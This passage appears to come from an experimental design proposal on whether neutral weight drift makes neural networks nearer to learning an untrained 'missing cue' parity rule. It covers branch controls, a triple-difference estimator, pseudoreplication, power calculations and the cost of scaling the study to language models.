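- 5 distractors, each on in half of the training examples, which the network has to learn to ignore
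- 1 cue, which is always off in training

When the cue is on, the target behaviour is to ignore the control bits and give the parity of group 1. The experimenter tests this on inputs whose control bits select another group. The parities of two separate groups agree half the time, so a network that ignores the cue scores 50% and one that follows the hidden rule scores 100%.

Before training, the experimenter zeroes the 128 weights leading from the cue. Only injected noise can then move them, as in the earlier example of a missing cue.

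For the five comparison targets, a distractor replaces the cue. The network has learned to ignore the distractors, so it scores about 50% on these targets too. But responding to a distractor would raise the training loss, so neutral drift should hardly affect how the network responds to distractors. Anything that makes the network easier to change in general should help with all six targets.

Building the comparison targets from five other missing cues would be a mistake, because drift would affect them as much as the main target, so subtracting their average would cancel out a real effect.

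Three sibling targets use the missing cue but require the network to answer for group 2, 3 or 4. They show whether drift favours one rule or merely makes the network react more strongly to the cue. Two further targets check the measurements. Any healthy network should quickly learn to swap the two answers, and no network should learn the parity of 29 task bits.

Results in the 2025 paper also suggest a way to test the nearness measure. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the parity of 16 bits alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. When the data also included its four 4-bit subtasks, 27 of 40 learned it. A network that already knows the subtasks should therefore be much nearer to the 16-bit parity than a fresh network. Michaud and colleagues trained on all the tasks at once, so a pilot would have to confirm that the subtasks also help when a network learns them first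 and is fine-tuned on the 16-bit parity later. If the measure cannot detect such a large difference, it is unlikely to detect the effect of drift.

### Parents, branches and amounts of drift

Each parent network trains from its own seed until it has learned all four subtasks and its loss has stopped falling. With ordinary labels, the loss would keep falling as the weights grew, even after every answer was correct. The experimenter therefore trains the network to be 95% confident in each answer, which gives the loss a minimum of about 0.199. Replacing parents that fail to learn introduces no bias, because they fail before the experimenter divides anything into arms.

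Each parent then supplies seven branches:

| Branch | Learning rate | Noise added to each weight per step | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | none | none | baseline checkpoint |
| Control | 0.1 | none | late learning and systematic pulls |
| Drift | 0.1 | 0.0002, flat directions only | |
| Half-noise drift | 0.1 | 0.0001, flat directions only | time, as opposed to distance |
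| Random noise | 0.1 | 0.0002, all directions | whether following the neutral set matters |
| Slow control | 0.05 | none | step size |
| Slow drift | 0.05 | 0.0002, flat directions only | step size |

All branches use plain SGD with large batches and no weight decay. The experimenter measures the drift and control branches after 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 steps. At these three points, the drifted weights will typically have moved 0.014, 0.028 and 0.057 along a perfectly flat direction. After 80,000 steps, switching on the cue adds a random vector of length about 0.64 to the inputs of the first hidden layer.

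Halving the noise and taking four times as many steps gives the same amount of drift. If nearness to the target depends on the distance drifted, the half-noise branch at 80,000 steps should therefore be as near as the drift branch at 20,000 steps. If it depends on the number of steps, the half-noise branch should match the drift branch at 80,000 steps.

The slow branches work similarly. The experimenter adds the noise separately from the gradient step, so halving the learning rate doesn't change the drift along flat directions. A gain caused by drift should therefore survive.

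The noise must also be weak enough not to raise the loss much. By the formula for a confined walk, noise of variance q raises the loss by about q/(4η) for each curved direction, where η is the learning rate. With these settings, the increase is 0.0000001 per direction and at most about 0.0026 in total, so a tolerance τ of 0.005, measured after the cooldown, is realistic.

### Two measures of nearness and the order of work

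The main measure is fine-tuning cost. The experimenter trains a copy of each branch on a mixture of ordinary examples and fresh examples of the target, and counts the target examples it has seen by the time it scores 95% on both. The nearness score is

N = −log₂(number of target examples)

so a rise of 1 means that the network needs half as many. Fine-tuning continues to a generous limit, so that nearly every copy passes eventually. A run counts as reaching the target only if it passes within a much tighter budget, which the pilot sets so that about 2% of control branches succeed.

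The other measure is solution density, the share of 1,000 noisy copies that reach a fixed pass mark of 60% on the target. With 2,000 test inputs, the score of a copy that guesses has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points around 50%, so it will almost never reach 60% by luck.

```
pilot, on 20 spare parents:
    set the budget, the noise for the density measure
    and the learning rates for fine-tuning
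write down the main test and the full analysis

for each of 180 seeds:
    train a parent until it knows all four subtasks
        and its loss is level
    copy it into seven branches and freeze one
    train the other six for 80,000 steps
    at each measuring point:
        copy the branch and cool the copy down
        record its loss, its outputs and how far it drifted
        measure nearness to all eleven targets
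    compute one contrast for this parent

test the 180 contrasts
```

The experiment needs a manageable amount of compute. Similar training jobs took Michaud and colleagues between 5 minutes and an hour each on one GPU, so 180 parents and their 1,080 trained branches would take between 105 and 1,260 GPU-hours. Measuring the four other trained branches only at the end limits the fine-tuning runs to about 22,000, which would take another 360 GPU-hours at a minute each.

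### The difference of differences

For each target j, the experimenter compares the change in nearness in the drift arm with the change in the control arm:

Dⱼ = (N_after − N_before)_drift − (N_after − N_before)_control

The main estimate is this contrast for the main target, minus its average over the five comparison targets:

E = D₀ − (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + D₅)/5

Both branches start as the same network, so their "before" scores are identical and cancel. The scores are still worth recording, because without them we can't tell whether the control arm's score also changed.

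Suppose the frozen copy needs 4,096 target examples. After 80,000 steps, the drift branch needs 1,024, a gain of 2.0, and the control branch needs about 2,900, a gain of 0.5. The verdict depends on the comparison targets:

| Invented case | Target | Gain in drift arm | Gain in control arm | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | main | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Real effect | comparison average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
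| General fragility | main | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| General fragility | comparison average | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

In the first case, E is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so drift cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 2.5 beyond what learning and general changes can explain. In the second case, E is zero, even though the result on the main target is the same. An experimenter who measured only the main target in the drift arm would have reported a fourfold saving in both cases.

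Economists call this estimate a triple difference. Olden and Møen (2022), in *The Triple Difference Estimator*, show that subtracting one biased contrast from another gives an unbiased result if the bias is the same in both. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) warns that the result may remain biased if the sources of bias differ between the contrasts.

Here, the contrast between the drift and control branches needs no such assumption, because the branches were identical until the experimenter added noise to one of them. Using the comparison targets does require the assumption, which here is that general fragility helps all six targets equally. If it contributes 1.5 on the main target but only 1.0 on the others, E will be 0.5 even without any real effect.

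The experimenter can check this in the pilot by deliberately damaging some parents, adding noise to every weight except those leading from the cue, and then measuring nearness to all six targets. Unequal gains in nearness would mean the comparison targets need changing before the experiment starts.

### Why each parent counts once

Three measurements of the same drift branch are not independent, because a branch that happens to be near the target at 20,000 steps will probably still be near it at 80,000. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error of treating related observations as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, he found it in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36%.

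Branches of one parent raise a similar problem. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest independent entity that can receive its own treatment. Each branch receives its own noise, so branches can count as separate units in a study of how drift affects one parent, but a claim about networks in general requires many parents.

The parents are likely to differ. Michaud and colleagues found that some neurons served several subtasks at once, and that the degree of entanglement between subtasks depended heavily on the seed. Drift might easily bring the hidden rule closer in a network whose groups share neurons but have no effect in one whose groups are separate.

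Suppose the experimenter takes 18 drift branches from each of 10 parents, and the outcomes of two branches from the same parent have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average outcome is then 1 + 17 × 0.5 = 9.5 times what it would be with independent branches, so the 180 branches contain about as much information as 19 independent ones.

Biologists who treat pregnant animals and study the young must also choose whether to count parents or offspring. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed such experiments and found that only 22% had replicated the correct unit. In the proposed design, each parent supplies one contrast, so the sample size is the number of parents.

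### How many parents

Suppose 2% of control branches reach the target within the budget, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual approximate formula for the number of runs per arm:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With p₁ = 0.02, p₂ = 0.10 and p̄ = 0.06, this gives

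n = (0.658 + 0.279)² / 0.0064 ≈ 137

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when the control arm has fewer than three expected successes. A standard correction for small counts raises the figure to about 162. Subtracting the average of the comparison targets adds about 7% to the variance if outcomes on different targets are independent, which raises the figure to about 173. The planned 180 parents leave a small margin.

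Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. By the uncorrected formula, a rise from 2% to only 6% takes about 376 runs per arm. But hundreds of runs are not unusual for small models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 to 250 seeds for each model size on two artificial tasks. Each run took up to six hours on one GPU.

Hickey and colleagues recommend planning for runs that drop out. Here, the experimenter should keep every branch after the fork, including those whose loss ends above the tolerance. Such branches will mostly be in the drift arm, so dropping them would bias the comparison. If more than a few exceed the tolerance, the noise was too strong and the experiment has not tested neutral drift.

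### Averages, tails and several tests

Suppose drift brings one network in ten much nearer to the target, a gain of 6, and takes the other nine slightly further away, a loss of 0.5 each. The average gain is 0.15. With 180 parents, the standard error is also about 0.15, so the average would be indistinguishable from zero even though a tenth of the networks would need only 1/64 as many examples. The geometry of random movement predicts roughly this pattern.

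Zhao and colleagues show that training runs can split into distinct groups. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples consistent with two grammatical rules. When tested on sentences that distinguished the rules, most six-layer models followed one rule perfectly, while some consistently followed the other. In another experiment, they reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further. The copies' MMLU scores fell into two clusters, but their training losses had a smooth distribution with a single peak.

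The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, so the pass mark had not created them. A drift experiment should run the same check and report the average gain, the share of runs that reach the target, and the whole distribution in each arm.

Eleven targets, two measures and three durations allow 66 tests, of which about three would come out positive by chance at the 5% level. The experimenter therefore names one main test in advance and uses the full 5% level only for that test. She takes the share of runs that reach the main target after 80,000 steps and subtracts the corresponding contrast for the comparison targets.

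The Holm method can correct the secondary tests for multiple comparisons. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. With four tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first p-value is below its limit and the second is above it, so only one result is significant, compared with three without the correction.

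If both measures of nearness must show a gain, the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because two false alarms would have to coincide. But this requirement makes a real effect easier to miss. If each measure has an 80% chance of detecting the effect and their errors are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

### What each result would mean

Suppose the main test is positive. The other branches and targets decide how to interpret it:

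| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The gain is specific to the missing cue, grows with the distance drifted and survives the lower learning rate | supports the hypothesis for this kind of network and target |
| The control arm gains as much as the drift arm | refutes it here: learning or a systematic pull is enough |
| All targets gain alike | refutes it here: the network has become easier to change in general |
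| The gain vanishes at the lower learning rate | refutes it here: the cause is step size |
| The gain is the same after a little drift and a lot | refutes it here: the cause is something that happens early, such as a quick move to a flatter region |
| The main and sibling targets gain alike, the comparison targets do not | drift makes the network react to the cue but favours no particular rule |
| More runs reach the target, the average does not improve | a few lucky runs, as the geometry predicts |
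| The average improves, the spread does not | probably a systematic pull |
| Random noise helps as much at the same loss | following the neutral set has no special advantage |
| Nearly all runs succeed in both arms, or none do | uninformative: the budget was wrong |

The outcome in the row about sibling targets may be the most likely form of success. Injected noise should not be biased toward group 1 over group 2, so over many parents the four rules should gain about equally. The hypothesis would then hold only in a weaker sense. Drift would make it easier for the network to learn some rule for the cue, and chance would determine which rule was closest in any one network.

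A null result can also be informative. If 4 of 180 runs succeed in each arm, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±3 percentage points, which rules out a rise of 8 points but not a rise of 1 point.

### Scaling up to a language model

Most of the design transfers, but the number of parents does not. The cue becomes a string of characters that never occurs in training, and the distractors become common strings that are irrelevant to the answer.

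Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 500 hours to train a 410-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, and about 5,000 hours for a 4-billion-parameter model. Training 180 parents would take about 92,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 900,000 at the larger.

Branches need much less compute. Training a 4-billion-parameter model for another 1,000 steps, at half a million tokens per step, takes about 8 GPU-hours. Running 180 pairs of drift and control branches from one parent would therefore take about 3,000 GPU-hours. The sample would look as large as before, but the result would apply only to that parent.

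| | Small network | Public Pythia runs | One 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parents | 180 | 50, ten at each of five sizes | 1 |
| Pairs of branches | 180 | 50 | 180 |
| Detectable rise from a 2% success rate | to about 10% | to about 19% | to about 10% |
| Result applies to | networks trained on this task | small language models | that one model |

The public runs in the middle column come from van der Wal and colleagues, who stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. The 19% figure depends on drift having the same effect at every size. With only the ten runs at one size, the success rate in the drift arm would have to be about 60% for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Testing the average gain would then make more sense, because ten pairs are enough to detect a gain about as large as the standard deviation of the paired differences.

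Zhao and colleagues' method of resetting the last layers is a compromise. It produces 80 different parents from one pretrained model with a moderate amount of compute, but the parents share all their other layers, so they are not fully independent.

Runs from the same parent can differ widely. Given the averages and standard deviations that Hoy and colleagues report for side effects on other tasks, they would have needed about 15 seeds per method, instead of three, to reliably detect the difference between evolution strategies and GRPO.

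The amount of drift also needs to be chosen more carefully than in the small network. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on four tasks in turn kept its earlier skills fairly well with 100 steps of evolution strategies per task, but lost much more of them with 300. By the random-walk formula, 300 steps take the model only 1.7 times as far as 100. An experimenter may therefore have little room to increase the distance before the drift stops being neutral.

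On a large model, the experimenter would probably have to give up the independent parents, the slow branches and the half-noise branch, and settle for a rough estimate of the flat directions. Without the slow and half-noise branches, she could no longer distinguish the effect of drift from that of step size or elapsed time. She should keep the frozen copy, the comparison targets, the random-noise branch and the cooldown, because they add comparatively little compute.
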